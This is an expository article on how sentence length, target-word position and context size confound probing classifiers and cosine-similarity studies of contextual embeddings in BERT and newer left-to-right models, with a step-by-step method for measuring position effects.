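# Sentence length and word position as confounds when probing contextual embeddings

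## What a probe of a word's vector measures, and how length and position enter

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors, without changing the model, to find out what those vectors encode, such as a word's sense or part of speech. When the vectors belong to words in sentences, the probe's score also depends on sentence length and the word's position, so a result about meaning or grammar can partly reflect these features of the data. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) found that context strongly altered a word's vector in BERT's upper layers when the sentences were short and the word always came second, but that this pattern did not carry over to longer sentences with the word in varying positions.

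### Tokens, layers and contextual embeddings

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's own, so the resulting vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the token itself. The base version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that many probing studies use, has twelve layers and 768 numbers per vector.

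The word "bat" has the same vector at the input in "The bat slept in a cave" and "The bat cracked at the handle". A few layers up, BERT's vectors for the two occurrences differ, because "slept" and "cave" have contributed to one and "cracked" and "handle" to the other. The vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word is a contextual embedding. Older systems such as word2vec produced static embeddings, with a single vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If a word consists of several tokens, researchers have to combine the tokens' vectors into one. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) averaged them in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*.

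A contextual embedding also changes for reasons that have little to do with word sense. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared vectors for the same word across sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, although they are hardly ambiguous. Ethayarajh interprets this to mean that the variety of contexts a word appears in drives the variation more than its number of senses does.

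Models also differ in which words can affect a vector. In BERT, the vector for "bat" depends on the words on both sides of it. In GPT-2 and Llama, which process text from left to right, it depends only on "bat" and the words before it. The two example sentences are the same up to and including "bat", so these models compute the same vector for both occurrences at every layer, and no probe of that vector can tell the animal from the club.

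### How a probe works, and what a high score shows

To probe for word sense, a researcher collects sentences that contain an ambiguous word and labels each one with the right sense. The word whose vector goes into the probe is the target word. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves the target word's vector at one layer, and sets some of the examples aside for testing. The rest serve to train the probe. In the simplest case, with two senses and a linear probe, the classifier computes

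s = w · h + b

where h is the saved vector, w a list of weights of the same size, and b a single number. It predicts "animal" if s is above zero and "club" otherwise. Training adjusts w and b. The score is usually the share of test examples that the probe gets right, and by repeating the procedure at every layer the researcher gets a profile of scores from the bottom of the model to the top.

A probe's score means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which needs a comparison such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or the same probe's score on a model with random weights. The random-weights comparison is demanding because probes can extract a good deal of information even from such a model. Belinkov also treats the score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data,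 and the probing dataset. Sentence length and word position enter through the probing dataset, and Belinkov notes that researchers had hardly studied how that dataset's size and composition affect results.

A high probe score shows that a property can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is trained after the model and plays no part in the model's predictions. Experiments that alter the vectors have given mixed results on whether models use the properties that probes recover. Belinkov's review describes one in which using a probe to adjust a model's vectors improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing a property that probes had recovered well did not necessarily harm the model's word predictions much.

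Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested the link between probe scores and behaviour across 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used three kinds of syntax probe, each trained to predict from the word vectors which word in a sentence depends on which. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If probes measured the syntax that models rely on, models with better probe scores should pass more pairs.

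The three probes did not clearly predict how accurate models were on BLiMP. Across the whole benchmark, the best-fitting probe accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant, and the worst accounted for none. Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents showed a significant relation, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on similarities between static word vectors, a task without syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

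Agarwal and colleagues also checked, for single sentences from four of the harder test sets, whether the probe found the dependency that seems to determine the right answer. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60% of cases. They tested 32 models, which is few for detecting a modest relation, used only English sentences, and did not intervene on the vectors. Their results give good reason not to infer a model's grammatical ability from a probe score, but they cannot show that models ignore the information that probes find.

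### Cosine similarity and the random-pair baseline

Some studies do without a classifier and compare vectors directly, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ethayarajh used it to define the self-similarity of a word, which is the average cosine between all pairs of its occurrences at a given layer. A self-similarity of 1 would mean that context has not changed the word's vector. Lower values indicate more contextualization, meaning that context has changed the vector more.

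Raw cosine similarity is hard to interpret because in many models the vectors of all words point in roughly similar directions (anisotropy). Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95. If unrelated words have an average cosine near 0, context has barely changed the word's vector. If they average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than random words are, and context has changed its vector a great deal. Subtracting a random-pair baseline, the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer, corrects for this. In GPT-2 this baseline was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose almost to 1 in the last layer, so comparing raw similarities between layers would have been badly misleading.

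The problem persists in recent models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports baselines from 0.79 for Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, though for vectors averaged over whole questions rather than for single words. This leaves a range of about 0.21 above the baseline for Aya and 0.02 for Qwen. A cosine difference of 0.01 is a twentieth of that range for Aya and nearly half of it for Qwen, so the study divides by the remaining range as well as subtracting the baseline. For single tokens, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) estimates the average cosine from 1,000 random pairs at each layer.

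High baselines are common but not universal. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models do not have this crowding of directions, so researchers have to measure the baseline in the model and layer they are studying rather than take it from the literature.

Length can affect cosine similarity when token vectors are averaged. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's vector as a direction common to all tokens plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens preserves the common direction and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. The averages of long texts are therefore closer to the common direction, and so to one another, whatever the texts are about. Random vectors not produced by a language model showed the same effect. In four models for computer code, the ratio of text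 lengths alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in a published measure of how close programs in other languages are to their Python versions. A single-token vector involves no such averaging, but a baseline for averaged vectors should use texts of the same lengths as those being tested.

### Why length and position cannot vary alone

Sentence length, target position and the amount of context on each side are tied together by simple arithmetic. Call the words before the target the left context and the words after it the right context. Then

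sentence length = left context + 1 + right context

target position = left context + 1

and it follows that sentence length equals target position plus right context. Once a researcher has fixed two of these quantities, such as position and length, the others have no freedom left. (Left context and position are really one quantity, a word apart.) Four sentences about the same bat show what this means in practice:

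| Sentence | Length | Target position | Left context | Right context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The **bat** slept in a cave | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| In a cave slept the **bat** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The **bat** slept in a cave near the old mill | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| On most summer days the **bat** slept in a cave | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

"The bat slept in a cave" and "In a cave slept the bat" both have six words, but the target, "bat", moves from second place to sixth, gaining four words on its left and losing four on its right. At a fixed length, moving the target always lengthens one context and shortens the other by the same amount. Adding "near the old mill" to the end of the first sentence makes the sentence and the right context longer, while the target stays in second place. Adding "On most summer days" to the front leaves the right context unchanged, but changes both the target's position and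 the sentence's length.

A difference between the first two sentences may therefore come from the change in position or from the loss of context to the right of the target. The counts here are in words, but a model's positions are numbered by token. An earlier word that splits into three tokens moves the target two places further along, so a study of the positions the model uses has to count tokens instead.

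### Confounds and mediators

A confound is a property of the data that varies with the property under study and could produce the result by itself. Suppose a researcher takes the animal uses of "bat" from encyclopedia articles, where sentences are long, and the sporting uses from newspaper headlines, which are short. A probe could then score well by using length alone, even if the vectors contained no information about sense. The source of the text is a common cause because it determines both the likely sense and the likely length.

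*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019), a guide to which variables an analyst should hold fixed, shows that controlling for a common cause removes the bias it creates. Controlling for a variable further along the same path can also work, since it blocks that path. In the bat example, comparing only sentences of equal length would block the path through length but not the one through vocabulary, which also differs between headlines and encyclopedias.

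A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, treat span length, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction concerns, as a mediator between a probing task and the layer where a probe can extract the information the task requires. Linking a pronoun to an earlier noun, for example, tends to involve words further apart than recognizing a name does. As Cinelli and colleagues point out, holding a mediator fixed blocks part of the effect, so it is a mistake when one wants to measure the whole effect. Holding span length fixed is right, however, if the question is whether two tasks would still differ with equal spans. If a study reports "controlling for length" without saying which effect it aims to measure, readers can't tell whether the control was appropriate.

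### Three effects on a probe's score

Suppose that the two senses of "bat" are equally common, and that the word is among the first three in the sentence in 80% of its sporting uses and comes later in 80% of its animal uses. A classifier given only the word's position (a position-only baseline) will then be right 80% of the time. A probe can match that score if the vector carries enough information about position, even if it carries none about sense. The baseline shows how much of the probe's score position could explain, but not whether the probe used position, since the vector may also encode sense.

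Even when both senses of "bat" occur equally often at every position, so that position gives no clue to the label, the word's vector may shift as the word moves. If a probe learns to separate the senses from sentences where "bat" is the second word, its boundary may be in the wrong place for sentences where "bat" is the tenth, and its score will tend to fall. In a study that compares vectors by cosine similarity, the same shift makes two occurrences of a word look less alike, which a researcher can mistake for an effect of their different meanings.

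A longer sentence can contain more evidence about a word's sense. "The bat was old" leaves the sense of "bat" open, while "The bat was old and slept in a cave" makes it clear that the bat is an animal. The probe's target is the same in both cases, but a probe on BERT's vectors may do better on the longer sentence because the vectors contain more information about the sense. That improvement is real, but it comes from the content of the added words rather than their number. Ten uninformative words would also lengthen the sentence without adding this information.

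Feng and colleagues trained probes on the vector of each word in turn in five-word sentences to predict, among other things, whether the subject or the object was animate. With the ordinary left-to-right Llama, probes had severe difficulty whenever the vector came from a word before the noun in question. With BERT they did well from every position. Llama's early vectors contain no information from the noun, and the resulting low scores could be mistaken for evidence about how the model represents position. Similarly, when "bat" moves from second place to sixth in the bat sentences, its Llama vector can draw on "in a cave slept" for the first time, so a higher score after the move can't be attributed to position alone.

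## How a word's position changes its vector

When "bat" moves from second place to sixth, its vector can reflect different context. In BERT, the move also affects the vector more directly, because the input to the first layer includes a position embedding, which depends only on the word's place in the input. Many newer models don't add position embeddings, and in those models position affects a word's vector through attention and through the unusual vector of the first token.

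### Position and segment vectors in BERT

Before the first layer, BERT adds up three learned vectors for each token:

x = w + p + s

The vector w depends only on the token, so it is the same for every "bat". The position vector p depends on the token's index, counted from a start token that BERT puts before the text. The segment vector s depends on whether the token is in the first or the second sentence, since BERT accepts two sentences as one input. In "The bat slept in a cave" and "In a cave slept the bat", "bat" has the same w and s but a different p, because its index is 2 in the first sentence and 6 in the second. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, also use learned position vectors.

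Each layer then has two steps: attention, and a small network that processes every token separately. Neither step replaces x. A residual connection adds the step's result to x, and layer normalization rescales the sum, so traces of p and s can reach the last layer. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, worked out what happens to s. One step turns x into

y = b + g ⊙ (F(x) + x − μ) / σ

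where F is attention or the small network, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in F(x) + x, and g and b are learned vectors. The sign ⊙ means number-by-number multiplication. Since x contains s, y contains g ⊙ s / σ. The next step multiplies this remnant by its own g and divides it by its own σ. After L steps the vector is

y_L = r + (g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ … ⊙ g_L) ⊙ s / (σ₁σ₂…σ_L)

where r stands for everything else. All words in the second sentence therefore have one shift in common, and all words in the first sentence have another.

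This derivation concerns whether a word is in the first or second sentence, not the word's index. The same algebra applies to the index, since p enters the sum in the same way as s, and Mickus and colleagues mention word position as a possible further cause of their results. The derivation does not give the size of the surviving term. F's input also includes s, so r depends on s, and a later step could cancel the shift.

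Mickus and colleagues measured the shift by running pairs of consecutive sentences from books through the large version of BERT. For each word, they grouped the last-layer vectors by whether the word occurred in the first or second sentence, then compared each group's distance to its own average with its distance to the other group's average. The vectors were closer to their own group's average, with a standardized effect size of 0.53. This is weaker evidence of a shift than it seems, because a group's average is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to the group, so the vectors would be closer to their own average even if the occurrences had been grouped at random. Chance differences are also larger for rare words, which fits the observation that very frequent words showed the smallest shifts. Splitting the same occurrences at random would show how much of the effect is due to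 chance.

Their test on whole sentences is more useful in practice. They summed the token vectors of each sentence and checked how well the cosine similarity of two sentences matched human ratings of relatedness. With both sentences in one input, the correlations on two benchmarks were 0.36 and 0.37. With each sentence in its own input, they rose to 0.48 and 0.59. Separate inputs remove the difference in segment vectors, give both sentences the same range of positions, and stop attention between them, so the gain has several possible causes. Whichever cause dominates, it is better to give BERT one sentence at a time when comparing word vectors across sentences.

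### Outlier numbers that come from position vectors

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) provides evidence about the position vectors themselves. The researchers ran film reviews and Quora questions through the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In 96.6% of BERT's vectors, dimension 557 had the smallest of the 768 values, whatever the word. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the largest value in every vector.

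Luo and colleagues traced BERT's outlier to the first position vector, which belongs to the start token. Number 557 is also the smallest in that vector, and no other position vector has this outlier. The learned vector g in BERT's early layers is unusually large at the same number. Because all tokens share g, layer normalization gives all of them the outlier, and residual connections carry it to later layers. In RoBERTa, number 588 is the largest in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onward.

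Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa twice from scratch, with and without position vectors, and the outlier appeared only in the model that had them. But the two models differ in much more than the outlier. Without position vectors, RoBERTa has no information about word order, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354 instead of 4.3.

An outlier that is nearly the same in every vector gives little information about where "bat" stands in a particular sentence. It mainly affects cosine similarity, because sharing one large number makes all vectors look alike. When Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero, most of the similarity between random words disappeared. They then used cosine similarity on Word-in-Context (WiC), a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Removing the outliers raised accuracy from 67.5 to 68.4% for BERT and from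 69.0 to 69.9% for RoBERTa. The accuracy of classifiers trained on averaged token vectors hardly changed, going from 85.9 to 85.4% for BERT on film-review sentiment. A classifier can learn to give an uninformative number a low weight, but cosine similarity has no such adjustment.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its vector. The probe was almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers and less accurate in higher ones, though RoBERTa's upper layers retained more position information than BERT's. Position is therefore almost fully available to a word-sense probe on a low layer of BERT.

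### Same-sense words at different positions

When a word has the same sense in two sentences, the similarity between its vectors should depend little on where it appears in each. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, tested this with seven models: ELMo, BERT, SenseBERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. Their text came from 83,277 English sentences averaging 14.9 words, with sense labels for 273,815 words. They averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs in which the same word had the same sense, then subtracted a random-pair baseline computed from 10,000 words. In BERT's last layer, the average similarity was 0.67 for same-sense pairs and 0.47 for random pairs, a difference of 0.20.

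This difference was largest in short sentences, fell as sentences became longer, and then levelled off. Wang and Zhang conclude that longer sentences change a word's vector more, but length also limits where a word can appear. Two occurrences in six-word sentences can be at most five places apart, and one word in six comes first, compared with one in thirty in a thirty-word sentence. Some of the length effect may therefore be a position effect, and Wang and Zhang report the two separately.

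Wang and Zhang also grouped pairs by the distance between the two words' positions. In ELMo, BERT, SenseBERT and RoBERTa, similarity was highest when both words had the same position and declined with distance. Among pairs at the same position, first words were unusually similar in every model except XLNet and GPT-2. Similarity above the random baseline was 0.422 for first words and 0.196 from the 17th word on (Wang and Zhang do not name the model). The difference, 0.226, is larger than the 0.196 by which same-sense words are more similar than random words later in the sentence.

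Part of speech does not explain the excess. Noun vectors were the most consistent across contexts, but only 3.0% of the nouns came first, compared with 13.8% of the adjectives. A harder problem is that Wang and Zhang used one random baseline for all positions. If different words in first position also resemble each other more than usual, the excess reflects a general similarity among first words rather than a more stable representation of their senses.

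### What a prefix changes

To separate the words from their position, Wang and Zhang put every sentence in quotation marks, or put "She said:" or "Document:" in front of it. The sentence itself stays the same, but its first word is no longer the first word of the input. These are the similarities above the random baseline, by the word's position in the original sentence:

| Input | 1st | 2nd–4th | 5th–8th | 9th–16th | 17th on |
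|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original sentence | 0.422 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.196 |
| In quotation marks | 0.320 | 0.243 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.205 |
| After "She said:" | 0.311 | 0.258 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.214 |
| After "Document:" | 0.314 | 0.259 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.210 |

The prefixes lower the similarity of first words by about 0.1 and slightly raise it everywhere else. The gap between first words and words from the 17th on shrinks from 0.226 to about 0.1. The remaining gap may come from the words that tend to open sentences, such as "Second" before a comma, which have similar contexts wherever they occur. It may also come from the prefixes, since they give every original first word the same left neighbour.

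Wang and Zhang then tested the WiC benchmark, labelling a pair of sentences "same meaning" if the cosine similarity of the target word's last-layer BERT vectors was above a single threshold used for all pairs. Accuracy was 53.5% when the target was the first word in both sentences and 67.9% for all other pairs. A threshold that suits most pairs is too low for first words, whose vectors are close even when the meanings differ. One of their examples is a pair of sentences that both begin with "Raise", in different senses. Adding quotation marks raised accuracy for first words to 61.9%, adding "She said:" raised it to 59.2%, and adding "Document:" raised it to 58.6%. Accuracy for the other pairs rose by a point or less.

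Adding a prefix is thus an easy but incomplete remedy, since accuracy on first words remained well below accuracy on the rest. The effect also depends on the layer. All three prefixes slightly lowered overall accuracy in BERT's first three layers, and all three raised it only in the last two. Researchers who compare layers should therefore report results with and without the prefix, because it can change how accuracy varies across layers as well as its overall level.

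### Why DeBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2 behave differently

In DeBERTa, the similarity between the vectors of two occurrences of a word hardly changed with the distance between their positions. Wang and Zhang attribute this to DeBERTa's relative position scheme. The model adds no position vector at the input, and its attention uses the distance between tokens instead. Two occurrences of "bat" therefore enter the first layer with the same vector, whatever their positions.

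DeBERTa still had the first-word effect, so position vectors cannot be its only cause. ELMo supports the same conclusion, since it processes text with a recurrent network and does not need position vectors. Wang and Zhang suggest that neighbouring tokens cause the effect, because every first word stands next to the same start token, which contributes similar information to all of them. This would also explain why a prefix helps.

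XLNet and GPT-2 showed almost no variation of any kind, but even random words had similar vectors in these models. Their cosine similarity in the last layer was 0.92 in XLNet and 0.97 in GPT-2, compared with 0.93 and 0.99 for same-sense words. Relative position encoding cannot explain the lack of variation in GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors like BERT. GPT-2 must have a first-word effect, because it processes text from left to right and so gives the same first word exactly the same vector in every sentence. The resulting similarity of 1 is only 0.01 above the average for same-sense words, a difference too small to see on a graph on the scale of BERT's results.

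Relative schemes also leave some position information in the vectors, as a comparison of matched models shows. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space!*, trained small six-layer models similar to BERT on the same text with different position schemes. One had learned position vectors at the input. Another added a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens. A third used rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates vectors inside the attention computation and is common in current models. Linear probes then predicted a token's place in a 512-token document and its relative place within its sentence, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The table gives R², the share of variation that the probe explained:

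| Scheme | Place in document, 2nd layer | Place in document, last layer | Place in sentence, 2nd layer | Place in sentence, last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Position vectors | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Distance in attention | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| RoPE | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The RoPE model's vectors contain little information about a word's place in the document, but almost as much about its place in the sentence as the vectors of the model with position vectors do. Lequeu and colleagues also trained a model that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of the vector, and all of its information about place in the sentence came from the meaning part. Grammar and punctuation probably supply this information, since subjects tend to come early and full stops come last. Choosing a RoPE model therefore does not remove position as a confound in a word-sense study,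 because place in the sentence is what varies in such a study. The models were small, and Lequeu and colleagues did not test left-to-right models.

The same work helps explain why position fades near the top of models like BERT. These models use the last layer's vectors to predict missing words, a task that mostly depends on meaning. When Lequeu and colleagues used only the meaning part for prediction, the position part kept its information in the last layer, but much of it disappeared there when they used both parts.

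### Paraphrases and end-of-sentence tokens

Natural sentences that put a word in different positions usually differ in meaning too. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, reduced this confound by comparing short phrases with nearly the same meaning. They took 2,181 pairs in which the same word had the same role in both phrases, and measured the similarity between the word's two vectors in BERT's last layer. Similarity tended to fall as the two positions got further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.29. "Action" had a similarity of only 0.28 between "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation".

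A correlation of −0.29 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in ranks, a modest effect given that the phrases were short and the changes in position were small. Paraphrasing keeps meaning roughly constant but can change a word's neighbours and grammatical role as well as its position, so the correlation is not purely an effect of position. In the example, "action" gains a preposition on its left and loses the noun it modifies on its right. Burdick and colleagues suggest that the vectors may reflect such differences in syntax.

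Position information also persists through more layers in some tokens than in others. In *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, a summary of their 2021 paper, Mohebbi and colleagues describe a probe that estimated the number of words in a sentence from the average of BERT's token vectors. Its accuracy fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last. They then calculated each token's contribution to the estimates and found that the full stop and the separator token that BERT puts after a sentence contributed most in the upper layers. Vectors for these two tokens still formed clear patterns by position in the last layers, while those for "the" and "and" did not.

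The final token's position nearly equals the sentence's length, so an average over all tokens contains information about length even in layers where ordinary words have lost most of their position information. A study that averages over the sentence can leave out the full stop and separator and check whether the score changes. This is less of a concern for studies of single target words, unless the targets include punctuation.

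### First tokens in current models

Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three widely used families of open models, process text from left to right and use RoPE. When attention compares a token at position m with one at position n, RoPE first rotates the two vectors by angles proportional to their positions. The resulting score is

qᵀ R(n − m) k

where q and k are the vectors that attention computes for the two tokens and R is a rotation that depends only on their distance. Nothing in this formula depends on m or n alone. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) confirms that copies of the same token enter a RoPE model with identical vectors at every position, and reports that differences between them then grow from layer to layer.

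Absolute position still has an influence, and Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced it to two causes in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* One is that later tokens have more tokens to attend to. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, and its attention weights sum to one. If all scores were equal, each weight would be a half at the second token and a third at the third, but would barely change between the 100th and the 101st. Ruscio and colleagues measured the share of variation in attention scores that absolute position explained beyond distance. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this share was 0.30 for the first five tokens, 0.08 for the next seven, and below 0.02 from the 26th on. These figures suggest that any effect on word vectors or probe scores would be largest in the first few tokens, but the paper did not measure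 that effect.

The other cause is the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Llama and Mistral automatically put a start token in this position. Ruscio and colleagues found that its vector was identical across eight different prompts at every layer they measured, and that its norm |h| was about 14 times that of a typical vector. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to index 8, the sink moved with it, which shows that the sink follows the token rather than the position.

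Qwen models have no start token, so the first word of the text takes this role. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Up to layer 6, the first token's vector was about as long as the others. At layer 7 it became hundreds of times longer, and from then on it pointed in nearly the same direction for very different inputs. "Bat" and "cave" as first words would thus probably have almost the same vector in Qwen's middle layers, a far stronger effect than the one Wang and Zhang found in older models. Some information about the word still gets through. In the older Qwen2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues could predict 91% of the variation in the main component of one attention head's output from the first token's identity, though this was at an early layer.

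Checking only the last layer can miss the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the extreme values arise in one or two early layers and persist through the middle of the model until layers near the end subtract them. In Qwen3-8B they last from the 7th of 36 layers to the final two, and in Llama 2 7B from the 2nd of 32 layers to the 31st.

The first token of a left-to-right model is a poor target for a word-sense probe anyway, so the danger is greater in studies that average over several tokens. One vector hundreds of times longer than the others dominates the average, so a phrase at the start of a Qwen input can seem to have almost the same vector whatever words it contains. Adding a prefix remains a good remedy because the phrase then no longer includes the first token. None of these 2026 studies compared words with the same sense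 at different positions, so they don't show whether current models have the gradual decline with distance that Wang and Zhang found in BERT.

The effect also depends on design choices that are changing, so results from one model family don't reliably apply to the next. Sun and colleagues suppressed the extreme values by altering the normalization, without making the models worse at predicting text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets part of the attention mechanism output nothing, which removes one reason for a sink to form.

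### Measuring the position effect before probing

Researchers can measure the effect in their own model using only sentences with sense labels and some neutral prefixes. The set-up must match that of the planned study, including the start token, the layers, and the method for combining a word's tokens.

1. Check the first few tokens at every layer. Compute the length of their vectors, and the cosine similarity between different words that stand first. If first-token vectors are ten times as long as the others, or if different first words have a similarity close to 1, put text before every target and keep the first token out of all averages.

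2. Compare same-sense pairs at different distances. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, proposed a suitable measure. It takes the average similarity of the same word at equal positions, subtracts the average at each other distance, and averages the differences. A value of 0 means that distance has no effect. Use pairs from sentences of similar length, and subtract a baseline from different words at the same two positions, so that a general crowding of first words does not count as agreement in sense.

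3. Move the target within otherwise unchanged sentences. Add prefixes of, say, two, five and ten tokens, with several wordings for each length. Differences between wordings of equal length show the effect of the added content, and any further difference between lengths suggests an effect of position. With BERT one can also raise the index numbers of the words without adding text. In a RoPE model, raising all index numbers equally should change nothing, because attention depends only on distances.

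4. Compare the result with the sense gap, which is the similarity of same-sense pairs minus that of different-sense pairs, for the same word at equal positions and in the same layer.

For comparison, Hofstätter and colleagues obtained a value of 0.176 for a small search-ranking model trained on passages in which answers tend to come early. They then cut each training passage at a random point and swapped the two parts, which spread the answers evenly. Training on these passages reduced the value to 0.021. Position effects can thus come from a model's training data as well as its architecture, so a fine-tuned model needs its own measurement.

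If moving a word changes its vector as much as changing its meaning does, that is a serious problem for any study that relies on cosine similarity. A large difference in accuracy between positions, like the 14 points between first words and the rest in Wang and Zhang's test, is also a serious problem for these studies. For trained probes, even a small position effect is a concern if the senses tend to occur at different positions, because a probe can put a high weight on a weak signal.

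## How much context to give the model, and on which side

When researchers run whole sentences through a model, a target word gets more context in a long sentence than in a short one, and a word near the start gets most of its context on the right. Researchers can instead set the context size, the number of words around the target that the model receives, and vary it deliberately. In BERT, two to four words on each side give a probe most of the information it needs to distinguish broad classes of meaning. In a left-to-right model such as Llama, researchers should first decide which side the context goes on, because words after the target have no effect on its vector.

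### The nearest words bring most of the gain

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) varied how much context they gave BERT while probing for 34 semantic classes. Their data are Wikipedia sentences in which each target word has a class label, such as "organization" for "Apple" the company and "food" for the fruit. For each class and each of BERT's twelve layers, they trained a small neural network (the probe) to predict whether a target word's vector belongs to the class. They counted a word as correctly classified if the probe was right in at least half of its sentences for that class. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

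With whole sentences, F1 reached 0.782 in the sixth layer and 0.835 in the twelfth. It rose by about 4 points from the first layer to the second, and the last two layers added very little.

Zhao and colleagues then cut the sentences to the target and 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on each side. Every layer improved as the context grew, but most of the improvement came from the first two to four words. One of their examples is "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", where "Zande" is a language rather than a people. The probe got this wrong when BERT received "Zande" alone and right with two words on each side, because the object of "speak" is usually a language. A verb or adjective next to a noun often narrows its class like this, so more distant words add little.

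Context size also changed the comparison between layers. With no context, all layers did about equally badly, and the advantage of the upper layers was clearest with eight or more words on each side. Two studies can therefore disagree about which layers are best for word meaning because one used short sentences and the other used long ones.

Two features of the set-up may make distant words look less useful than they are. First, many sentences are too short to fill the larger windows. In a 25-word sentence with the target in the middle, for example, BERT gets the same input whether the window is 16 or 32 words on each side. Second, the probe only has to be right in half of a word's sentences, so a long context that helps in a minority of them may not change the score.

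In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the sentences whole but restricted BERT's attention while training it to tag parts of speech. Accuracy was 88.6% when each word could attend only to itself, 97.3% with two words on each side, and 97.7% without the restriction. Restricting attention limits context less than cutting the sentence does, because each word's representation already includes information from its neighbours at the layer below. With two words on each side, information can travel up to 24 words over twelve layers. Cutting the input is therefore a better way to measure what a given context size contributes.

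### Averaging suffers from too much context

As a baseline without attention, Zhao and colleagues averaged the input vectors of all the tokens in the context. For most context sizes, this baseline beat only BERT's first layer, and with whole sentences, BERT's last layer scored 0.16 higher. The baseline did slightly worse with contexts of 16 or 32 words on each side.

The baseline's scores fell as the context grew because averaging dilutes the information about the target word. With k words on each side, the target contributes 1/(2k + 1) of the average, which is 1/5 for k = 2 and 1/65 for k = 32. BERT avoids this because attention can give irrelevant words a low weight, so its scores kept rising slightly.

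### Why BERT can also use 75% of the sentence

Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, estimated that BERT uses about 75% of a sentence, which seems hard to reconcile with a window of a few words. They trained their own copy of BERT and tested it on about 12,900 English sentences averaging 20 to 21 words. They replaced the target word with BERT's mask token, so the model had to predict it from context. Then they masked the context words one by one, each time choosing the word that mattered least to the prediction.

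They stopped masking context words when the log-probability of the right word had fallen by 0.2, which is an 18% fall in probability (for example, from 0.50 to 0.41). About 75% of the context was then still unmasked, or 15 of the 20 context words in a 21-word sentence. This share was the same for short and long sentences, so the number of words BERT uses grows with sentence length. This fits Wang and Zhang's finding that vectors for the same word sense become less alike in longer sentences.

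The two studies measured different things:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target word | In the input | Masked |
| What the context has to settle | One of 34 classes | The exact word |
| How they removed context | Cutting it off | Masking it |
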